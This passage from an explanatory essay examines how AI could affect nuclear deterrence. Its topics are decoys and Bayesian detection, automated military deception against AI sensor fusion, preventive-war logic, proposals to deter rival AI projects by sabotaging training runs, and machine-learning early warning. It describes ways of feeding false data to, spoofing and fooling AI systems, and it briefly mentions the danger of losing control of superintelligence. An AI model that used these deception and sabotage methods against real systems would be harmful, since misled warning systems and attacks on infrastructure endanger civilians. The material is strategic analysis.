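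Lin adds that NP-hardness describes only the worst case, and that the cases commanders meet may be much easier. Software can also look for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computing. Lin thinks the system could be very useful if its designers understand the problem well enough to make good simplifying assumptions.

Both qualifications are fair for an ordinary battle, but they help less with a disarming strike. A commander hunting tanks can accept an answer that misses a third of them, whereas an attacker who misses a few nuclear launchers may lose several cities. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an earlier article that set out much of the book's argument, also warns that an opponent who knows which approximations the software uses can arrange its forces to exploit them. It adds that some analysts consider today's usual fusion methods unsound, meaning they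 could give a wrong answer even with good data and perfect programming.

Complexity theory gives good grounds for doubting that anyone will ever see everything, but it does not prove that a particular small force is safe. The hider cannot produce the theory's worst cases at will, and a small country may have only a few dozen launchers on a few hundred roads.

### One launcher and nine decoys

A small example shows what decoys do to a finder's calculations. One real launcher stands among nine decoys. The finder's sensor flags the real launcher 90 per cent of the time and each decoy 10 per cent of the time, so a flag is nine times likelier from the real launcher. Before any reading, the odds that a given object is real are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

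new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 9 = 1.

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 0.50, so half of all flagged objects are real. If the owner builds better decoys that the sensor flags 60 per cent of the time, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the new odds are 1.5/9, or 1 to 6. The probability that a flagged object is real is then only about 0.14. The sensor still recognises the real launcher as often as before, but it now also flags five or six decoys.

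An attacker needs more warheads when its sensor flags decoys as launchers. According to Geist and Lohn, attacking a moving launcher takes three large submarine-launched warheads. If the decoys move too, attacking every flagged object would take about 540 warheads for a hundred launchers with the poor decoys and about 1,890 with the good ones. In both cases, around ten launchers would escape because the sensor never flagged them.

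Looking again helps, but much less when the decoys are good:

| How much likelier a flag is from the real launcher | Chance that a flagged object is real | Flags in a row that bring the chance to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 times | 0.25 | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 0.14 | 11 |
| Equally likely | 0.10 | No number is enough |

The last column assumes that each reading is independent of the others, which favours the finder. A decoy with the right shape but the wrong temperature will fool a radar every time, so a second radar pass adds almost nothing, while an infrared camera would add a lot. This is the best argument for combining many types of sensor. To fool the combination, a hider has to add a heater to the decoy, then a radio, then tyre tracks.

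The finder also has to know how much likelier a flag is to come from a real launcher than from a decoy. Suppose the hider has improved the decoys, but the finder still believes that a flag is nine times likelier from a real launcher. After two flags on the same object, the finder's software reports a 90 per cent chance that it is real, when the true chance is 20 per cent. The finder could correct the error by studying objects it knows to be real, but the hider can make such examples scarce. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a military could also add the telltale flaws of faked signals to its genuine radio traffic, so that software trained to spot fakes would reject the genuine signals.

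Always showing the rival something false is a mistake, because the rival can learn to believe the opposite. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) analyzes a simple contest in which one player tries to detect which of two plans the other has chosen. If the second player completely controls the signal the first player sees, the best policy is to send a true signal half the time. The signal then carries no information, and the first player does no better than a coin toss. This result assumes that the first player expects decoys. A player who doesn't expect them and acts on the signal does worse than a coin toss.

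### What the finder's model leaves out

Bayes' rule moves belief around only among the possibilities that somebody has put into the model. An appendix to Geist's book deals with what he calls "ontological confrontation", in which one side acts outside the categories that the other side's model contains. (In computer science, an ontology is a list of the kinds of thing that a system can represent.)

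Suppose the finder's software assumes that exactly one of the ten objects is the launcher, but the owner has moved the missile into an ordinary freight wagon. The software gives that possibility a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The probabilities for the ten objects must also add up to one, although all ten are now decoys. As readings accumulate, one decoy will usually look more like the launcher than the others by chance, and the software will give it a rising probability of being the launcher, so more data makes the error worse. A designer could add a category for "something else", but would then have to specify what readings to expect from it, which nobody knows.

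The war in Ukraine provides a real example of acting outside a rival's categories. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) describes how Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers in 2025 and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Russian guards presumably saw the trailers and took them for ordinary ones.

Deception can also leave an observer with too many explanations. According to a review in the journal *Insight Turkey*, Geist calls one such approach engineered multistability, borrowing a cognitive science term for images that can be seen in more than one way. A state arranges its forces so that each observation fits several plausible explanations and its rival cannot confirm or rule out any of them. Geist and Blumenthal give the example of a computer-generated image that went viral in 2019, which looks like a cluttered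 room at first glance but contains no identifiable object. They ask whether a military could make a battlefield similarly confusing with decoys, fake signals and careful placement of real equipment.

### Fog-of-war machines

Geist calls a system that automates all this a "fog-of-war machine". The fog of war, a phrase associated with the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz, refers to how little commanders know during a battle. Armies have always tried to keep their enemies uncertain, but haphazardly. British deception planners in the Second World War convinced Germany that the Allies would land near Calais instead of in Normandy, yet one historian compared the planners to students preparing a hoax. Commanders have often refused to commit troops and equipment to deceptions that might fail.

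A fog-of-war machine would work roughly as follows. The hider measures how its own forces look to radar, infrared cameras and radio receivers, which it can do at any time. It then builds a simulation of the rival's sensors and tracking software. A program searches for the combination of decoys, false signals and real movements that most confuses the simulated system for a given cost, and repeats the search as satellites pass and conditions change. The *Insight Turkey* review lists several tools Geist has in mind: false data fed into a rival's systems in real time, physical objects that mislead image-recognition software, forged radio signals and altered pictures.

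The hider has an advantage because it knows the truth about its own forces and can test its deceptions against that knowledge, while the finder has to build its software from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Better detection methods do not necessarily remove this advantage, because the hider can use them to find out what gives its weapons away. Geist thinks a state would gain more by ruining a rival's all-seeing computer than by building its own. He calls this approach "anti-WOPR", after the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

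Geist has continued to develop the argument since the book appeared. In April 2025 he discussed it on the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda's podcast. Panda (2025), in *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes the episode as covering the limits of computers and the problem of adapting AI to military deception. Geist was also one of seven co-authors of a RAND study led by Burdette (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, which recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study envisages software that directs swarms of decoys, times movements for gaps in satellite coverage and occasionally reveals real forces to add to the confusion. The study argues that even a superintelligent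 AI could not analyse information it does not have.

Some of this is already military practice. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese military trains troops to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed bad data to an opponent's systems and to overload its computers with noise. It also trains its officers to notice when their machines are wrong. These are methods for conventional war. No government has said that it uses automated deception to protect nuclear weapons, though one that did would have little reason to announce it.

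### Whether detection could outpace deception

Several specialists, three of them quoted in Lin's review of Geist, expect AI to help those searching for nuclear forces more than those hiding them. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, wrote in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with big-data analysis, were making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Paul Bracken thinks deep learning will finally combine data from many kinds of sensor, and James Johnson expects it to make hunting mobile missiles faster and cheaper. A paper published by the Australian Department of Defence partly supports both sides. It sums up the near-term military use of AI as "find and fool", and rates machine learning as better and much faster than people at picking hidden objects out of a cluttered background, but also as easy to fool.

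The most serious evidence against Geist is historical. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War more successfully than most scholars believe, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than analysts admit. If that is right, the advantage Geist gives to the hider is at least not automatic.

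A state can deceive a sensor only if it knows roughly what the sensor detects. The Soviet navy, for example, took no countermeasures until its spies revealed that the Americans were tracking its submarines. A state today may spend heavily on decoys that fool satellites while its crews' mobile phones reveal where the launchers are.

Lin also objects that many of those who expect better sensors to expose nuclear forces are comparing future sensors with present-day forces. He finds it absurd to suppose that states would do nothing as their weapons became vulnerable. When missile defences appeared, states with missiles added multiple warheads and decoys. When radar exposed bombers, air forces learned to jam it and fly low. States have repeatedly recovered from such threats, although a force may be exposed for some years before its owner catches up.

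The outcome probably depends on who is hiding. A large, rich state with good AI can study its own signature and keep improving its decoys. A small state facing a much more advanced rival may not know what the rival can see, and its decoys may be poor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is about this kind of gap. Geist's theoretical limits still apply to the stronger state, since no amount of intelligence can recover information that its sensors never collected. But they do not guarantee that the weaker state can keep that information from the sensors.

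### A world in which deception wins

If hiders do keep their advantage, Geist expects what he calls a deception-dominant world, in which governments could no longer judge whether attack or defence was stronger. Older debates were about whether a new technology favours attack or defence, whereas deception can favour either. It may lead an attacker to aim at the wrong place, but it does not protect anyone from the weapons that land. Ukraine used the trailers to attack, and some of the aircraft it destroyed were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

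States would then protect their arsenals mainly by interfering with what their rivals can see, and Geist thinks they will have no choice. He titles his conclusion "(Tempered) Optimism", and the optimism is that a disarming strike will remain out of reach. A leader who knows that half the targets may be inflatable decoys will not risk the country on a strike that must hit every real one. Lonergan summarises the book as an argument that AI could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

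This optimism has limits, because states that know they are missing something will not feel safe. Geist and Blumenthal predicted a "more jittery world", with more vigilance, more spending and forces worn out by constant readiness. They also doubted that openness would help much, because each side would suspect the other of staging what it revealed.

Decoys can also endanger bystanders. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises the question of what a state owes to civilians who live where its deception leads the enemy to strike. The law is unsettled even for conventional weapons. In a nuclear conflict, a convincing decoy in a populated district would make that district a target for a warhead.

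Geist also wants to change how states think about deterrence. He proposes "reconstructivism", which the *Insight Turkey* review describes as the idea that a state should try to influence how an adversary interprets the world, as well as how it weighs costs and benefits. The reviewer admires the book but notes that it says little about South Asia or the Middle East and offers no specific recommendations for arms control or crisis management. The lack of recommendations matters more here, because a state that has spent years feeding false data to a rival's sensors will find it hard to make that rival believe its reassurances.

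### Where the weapons are, and what the rival intends

Uncertainty about where weapons are makes a first strike less attractive. In the model of a leader who must strike or wait, it keeps the expected loss from a first strike high, which keeps the threshold for striking near 0.95. This works only if the attacker realises that it may be looking at decoys. An attacker whose software reports a probability of 90 per cent when the true probability is 20 per cent is not restrained by the uncertainty, and may be more dangerous than one with no tracking system.

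Uncertainty about what a rival is doing can raise or lower p, the leader's estimate of how likely an attack is. Suppose that in a calm period a leader puts p at 0.05, then receives a report that the rival is dispersing its missiles. Such a report is normally twenty times as likely before an attack as at other times, so by Bayes' rule p rises to 0.51. If the rival constantly moves decoys around, the same report may be only twice as likely before an attack, and p rises to just 0.10. The decoys have a calming effect here because they make reports of dispersal common even when no attack is coming.

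In a severe crisis, the same uncertainty does harm by weakening reassuring evidence. Suppose a leader already thinks an attack is 70 per cent likely, then sees that the rival's missiles are back in their garrisons. If seeing them there is twenty times as likely when no attack is coming as when one is, the leader's estimate falls to 10 per cent and the crisis eases. If the missiles may be dummies, seeing them there might be only twice as likely when no attack is coming, and the estimate falls only to 54 per cent.

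Deception therefore tends to leave leaders believing what they believed before, which is dangerous if the two states already feared each other but harmless if they were fairly relaxed. A p of 0.54 is still far below the threshold of 0.95, so secure forces continue to deter an all-out strike. But it exceeds the threshold of 0.50 that applies when waiting already means losing nearly everything, as it might for a state that is losing a conventional war. It is also high enough to make a government raise its alert level or give its commanders authority to launch. The rival would see these steps and would also be uncertain about what they meant.

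Knowing where every unit is would not necessarily reveal what it is about to do. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes an early experiment with RAID, a program that predicts an enemy's moves. The program identified four of the enemy team's nine feints and the human staff identified three, even though both could see every unit on the map. Nine feints are too few to show which was better, and current AI might do much better than either. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016), which describes the same program, adds that a clever deceiver can partly predict the wrong conclusions such software will reach. A deceiver could therefore steer a rival towards a particular belief, which in a nuclear crisis might frighten the rival more than the deceiver expected.

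Doubt about one's own systems can likewise be stabilizing or destabilizing. A government that suspects someone is feeding its sensors false data may discount an alarm, which could save it from a terrible mistake. But it may also distrust the absence of an alarm. If its satellites show nothing unusual, a frightened staff will be inclined to think somebody has blinded them. *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* raises the broader concern that unverified and manipulated information makes it harder to understand an adversary's capabilities and intentions, and so increases the risk of inadvertent war. Forged video and false alarms are the most obvious examples of such information.

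Geist does not think safe submarines settle the question of stability, and has since worked on this side of the problem. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that simulates a crisis between decision-makers who may misperceive each other or act irrationally. It is meant to flag strategies that carry more risk of escalation than they appear to. Its designers do not claim that it predicts what any real leader would do, so it cannot show how dangerous a deception-dominant world would be.

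In her essay, Lonergan reports Geist's view that deception could preserve deterrence, but she also describes opacity, which she links closely to deception, as something that fundamentally confounds it. Deterrence is more likely to fail, she writes, when states have incomplete information about each other. Both points can hold because they concern different kinds of information. Deterrence is stronger when an attacker cannot find the launchers, but weaker when the attacker cannot tell how many there are, what would provoke their use, or whether they are preparing to fire.

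In principle, a state could hide the first of these and reveal the rest. It could move its launchers unpredictably all year round, so that movement during a crisis would not be a sign of anything unusual, and still let inspectors count them. It could also still stage a display, but an inspector standing beside a missile is harder to fool than a satellite. States would have to set up such arrangements in peacetime, because they are unlikely to admit inspectors once a crisis has begun. They would also have to limit their deception, which a military that relies on confusing its enemy in a conventional war may be unwilling to do.

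## Expecting a rival to pull ahead

A leader who trusts the country's retaliatory forces today may still expect a rival's AI to make them useless later, and may want to act before that happens. Inspectors can count the rival's missiles, but the count does not show how strong the rival will be in ten years. A state can therefore start a preventive war even when it judges present forces correctly and does not fear an imminent attack.

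In the model of a leader who must choose whether to strike or wait, such a forecast raises C, the loss from waiting, which lowers the threshold for striking. But the model takes this loss as given. Two governments that both saw the shift coming would have good reason to negotiate, because a war would destroy much of what they were arguing about.

### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the obstacle as a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to ask for no more than it has now. Once it is stronger, it can get more by threatening war, and no authority above the two states can hold it to its promise. The declining state foresees this and has little reason to trust the promise. It may then fight to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect the rival ever to attack. War can start this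 way even when both sides fully understand each other's strength and aims.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

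Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when this happens. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as territory. A war settles the division for good, and the winner keeps whatever the fighting has not destroyed. The condition uses two quantities:

- Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war, from p now to p + Δ later.
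- d is the fraction of the value that fighting destroys.

If both states care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is what the fighting costs.

Suppose the rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today and will have a 70 per cent chance later, so Δ is 0.3. War destroys a fifth of the value, so d is 0.2. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period. If it waits, the rising state will accept no less than it could get by fighting, which is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. That leaves the declining state 0.44, so it does better to fight now. If war destroyed a quarter of the value instead, fighting would bring 0.45 and waiting 0.475, so the declining state would keep the peace.

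Powell stresses that the shift in power has to be fast as well as large. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make concessions for years before it becomes dominant, and the other side gains less from a war. People who think in these terms worry about AI because it could shift power quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems that improve it further. One state could then gain a decisive advantage very quickly.

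### What retaliation does to the cost of fighting

Powell's condition fails whenever war destroys half the value or more, because Δ is a change in a probability and cannot exceed 1. A nuclear war between states that can both retaliate would destroy far more than half. If d is 0.9 in the example above, the declining state gets only 0.06 by fighting now. It gets 0.93 by waiting, because the rising state would get only 0.07 from a later war and so cannot demand much by threatening one.

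Fearon applied similar reasoning to AI thirty years after his original article, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Fearon argues that even a state made vastly richer by AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Like Geist, Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible, and he sees no reason for panic or preventive attack.

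The protection disappears if a leader expects to lose the ability to retaliate. Powell's condition uses the same d before and after the shift, but a leader might expect the rival to be able to win a later war with little damage to itself. Suppose the rival would then be certain to win and war would destroy only 5 per cent of the value. The declining state could keep just 0.05 by waiting, slightly less than the 0.06 it would get from a nuclear war today.

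But if the forecast is wrong, waiting still yields 0.93, so starting a nuclear war is the better choice only if the leader is about 99 per cent sure of the forecast. These figures are illustrative, but any similar set gives much the same answer, because the leader would be exchanging a possible disaster for a nearly certain one.

### A forecast of cheap weapons

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made a detailed forecast of this kind in June 2026. He thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost rather than physical limits, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90 percent.

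His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to neutralise a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cuts the leading state's cost per interceptor to $100,000 while the other state's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender has the advantage. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

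Pimpale supports the tenfold figure with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Most of this pays for mental work that AI might do. But even if all of it became free, production would still cost 31 to 51 per cent of the current total, so rockets would cost about a third to a half of what they do now. For rockets to cost a tenth as much, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because engineering and testing account for much of the price of components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Production savings on this scale are possible, but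 they are the least certain step in the forecast.

Cheap satellites would also need a way to detect submarines. Pimpale relies on the surface wakes that moving submarines leave in certain conditions, and on lasers that can reach about 200 metres down in clear weather. Sanchez reviewed detection technologies and found no comparable breakthrough. Fearon objects that even a brilliant design has to pass through factories, procurement offices and military training, each with its own delays and disputes.

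A government could act on the forecast before the 2030s. It would see no point in building more weapons, since the rival could counter each one for less than it cost. Pimpale lists other options, such as disrupting the rival's supply chain or sabotaging the training of its AI, but he thinks they would work only if the lagging state used them early. He also thinks the leading state would have no incentive to sign a treaty that benefited only the other side. A lagging government that believed all this would conclude that its chance to act was running out and that it could not expect a deal, which is the situation Fearon described in 1995. Pimpale warns that believing the forecast could be enough to make governments enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning and target each other's AI and chip industries.

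### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. Its concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built and controlled it might be able to dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would also endanger them. Rivals therefore have reason to threaten any project that looks like a bid for dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

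If the threat works, nobody pulls far ahead, Δ stays small and the commitment problem does not arise. If it fails, a leader has to decide whether to carry it out. Suppose the leader in the example above sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will escape retaliation. Waiting is then worth about 0.75. The leader would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 20 per cent for sabotage that was certain to stop the project, or up to about 11 per cent if the sabotage had only an even chance of working. The same leader would never start a nuclear war deliberately, so a forecast far too weak to justify war can still justify a limited attack that might lead to one.

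MAIM depends on each side knowing how far the other has got, but software is hard to observe from outside. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI's capabilities are also often wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that sabotage could be relatively easy if progress requires large training runs. If progress comes from better algorithms instead, rivals may have less to detect or destroy.

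The two sides also need a red line, an act that both know will bring an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the example of training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability, and adds that the side threatening to attack must be able to monitor whatever line it chooses. Such a line would be hard to draw because the same training also produces commercial software. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND researcher Karl Mueller points out that a precise line lets a rival safely go right up to it. Leaders also dislike rigid commitments, and he notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such threats in the past decade.

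A line is useless if only one side believes in it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that MAIM can work only if the main decision-makers already accept it. An American company might see a new data centre as an ordinary investment while Chinese officials see it as the start of a bid for dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

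Retaliation in kind would not deter a lagging state very well. Mueller compares the lagging state to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen, because the leading state has more AI to lose. To deter sabotage, the leader would have to threaten something worse. A cyberattack might delay a project for a few months, after which its owner would restore the system and protect it better. The attacker would then have to give up or escalate to missiles. The United States or China, both nuclear-armed, might answer a missile attack on its soil with strikes on the attacker's own territory. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons would discourage the largest attacks, but that some sabotage would be too small or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response. Neither side would know in advance exactly where that threshold was.

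Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend that states agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. These measures would help, but they would require each state to leave its most valuable AI projects exposed. Mueller's first suggestion for preventing attacks is to do the opposite by hardening the facilities, concealing them and building spares. A state that followed his advice would weaken MAIM, and its rival might want to attack before the work was finished. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, so the dangers of MAIM do not by themselves show that states would be safer without it.

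### How likely a preventive war is

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but also cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. The record since 1945 is more reassuring. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China was about to get the bomb, but held back. States have attacked nuclear programmes elsewhere, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but the targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

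RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Powell's condition suggests why. A state with the monopoly is at its strongest and expects its advantage to shrink as others catch up, and it may also believe that its AI has reduced the losses it would suffer in a war.

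Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that seems harmless. An attack might not stop the research, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The last reason is getting weaker. In 2024 an official American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

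They offer the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, since the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. But the United States imposed a naval blockade and negotiated instead of bombing Cuba, so the case supports the prediction that a frightened government will gamble on a limited measure. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state acquires it. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the damage nuclear retaliation would cause, unless leaders are very sure that a rival will pull ahead.

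They are unlikely to be so sure, because even specialists disagree about the timing. In the 2025 collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. A government that accepted the earlier date would feel much more pressure to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes this pressure in a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who thought the first state to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, but they had all received the same scenario,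 so their disagreement came from their different beliefs about AI.

China may not see the contest as a winner-take-all race. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and put it to better use. Sabotage would then destroy the research that China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

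The leading state could try to reduce its rivals' incentive to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may do well to give away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. Sharing AI technology would be a modern equivalent. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could promise not to use a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. They find that such a promise would be very hard to make if a rival is certain that America will get that advantage. The reward for breaking the promise would be enormous, and a later president might not share the intentions of the one who made it.

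A rival is easier to reassure if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. A rival that gave each of these an even chance, independently of the others, would see only a one in eight chance of the worst outcome. The American promise would then need to reduce only a modest fear, and might need to hold only until others caught up. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more feasible under realistic uncertainty. The promise would be most useful early, before AI progress removes the first two doubts and leaves the rival relying only on American intentions.

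## False warnings, forged evidence and the people who judge them

A government has years to check a forecast that a rival will pull ahead in AI, but only minutes to check a report of incoming missiles. A false report can raise p, a leader's estimate of how likely an attack is. AI could create new kinds of false report and catch some of the old ones.

### The alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon afterwards four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

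Petrov doubted the alarm for three reasons. He later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Soviet ground radars had also detected nothing, and he did not fully trust the satellites, which were new.

In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) writes that the world escaped a possible Soviet counterattack only because Petrov judged the alarm to be false. That may give Petrov slightly too much credit, since officers above him could have had the same doubts. But nobody knows how they would have responded to a confirmed warning, and relations with Washington were very bad at the time.

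### What AI would change in early warning

The 1983 error did not involve machine learning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, and that people interpret the results. A machine-learning system would go further by learning from examples what a launch looks like.

The first difficulty is that there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples to train such a system on. Horowitz expects them to use simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. Dumbacher thinks they would add records of missile tests and of objects tracked in space. A simulation contains only what its designers thought of, and to prepare a system for the 1983 false alarm, they would have had to think of sunlight striking clouds at an unusual angle.

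Peacetime testing can measure how often a warning system raises false alarms in quiet conditions. About 30,000 checks without a false alarm would give 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 checks. But peacetime testing cannot show how often the system would miss a real attack, or how it would behave in a crisis, when the rival may be dispersing missiles, holding exercises and jamming radars.

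Mistakes may also be harder to recognise. Petrov knew the machine had counted only five missiles, which seemed too few. A machine-learning system might report an attack with 97 per cent confidence and give no reason that an officer could check. That figure would be based on the system's training data, so it could be high even for an event unlike anything in that data.

An enemy, or a third party that wanted two other countries to fight, might deliberately cause a false alarm. Horowitz lists hacking and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) among the risks. The heat of a rising missile is hard to imitate, so it would probably be easier to alter the data on its way to the warning centre.

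Finally, AI could make separate sensors fail together. Sunlight on a cloud can fool a heat-sensing satellite without producing a radar echo. If one model interprets both streams of data, a single flaw can affect both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting in Washington of more than 60 specialists, who thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites might make an accidental error more likely. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, warns that a small error in one model can spread to others that use its output.

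### What an alarm means

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks. Even with this accuracy, the probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm sounded.

If the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 100,000, then 100 of every 10 million checks would coincide with an attack, and the system would detect 99 of these. The other 9,999,900 checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, so any given alarm would have about a 9 per cent chance of being real.

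Now say that a crisis has raised the prior to 1 in 100. In a million checks, 10,000 would coincide with an attack and the system would detect 9,900. The other 990,000 would produce 99 false alarms. An alarm would then be true about 99 per cent of the time, although the system is exactly as reliable as before. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

probability that an alarm is true = 0.99 × prior / (0.99 × prior + 0.0001 × (1 − prior)).

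The first prior is too high for a calm period. If the system checks once an hour, a prior of 1 in 100,000 implies about an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear attack each year. The system would also raise about one false alarm a year. With a more realistic prior, almost every peacetime alarm would be false.

A second sensor can help a great deal. The table adds a radar that detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100 checks:

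| Prior chance of an attack | After a satellite alarm | If radar confirms it | If radar sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm) | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tense) | 91% | 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (severe crisis) | 99% | 99.99% | 50% |

The figures in the radar columns hold only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If one model processes data from both and makes the same mistake with each, the radar's confirmation adds no evidence. In the calm case, officers would then believe an attack was 91 per cent likely when the evidence supported only 9 per cent.

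The figures in the crisis row also depend on false alarms staying as rare as in peacetime. If exercises and jamming raised the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100 checks, a satellite alarm in a severe crisis would be true only about half the time. Officers who had learned in quiet years how far to trust the system would have no way of knowing this.

After an alarm, a leader's choice is no longer between striking first and waiting. Launching cannot destroy missiles that are already in flight, and its main military benefit is to use silo missiles before the attack destroys them. Say that launching on a false alarm costs 100, because it starts a nuclear war, and that waiting costs L if the attack is real. Launching reduces the expected loss only if

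p × L > (1 − p) × 100, or equivalently p > 100/(100 + L).

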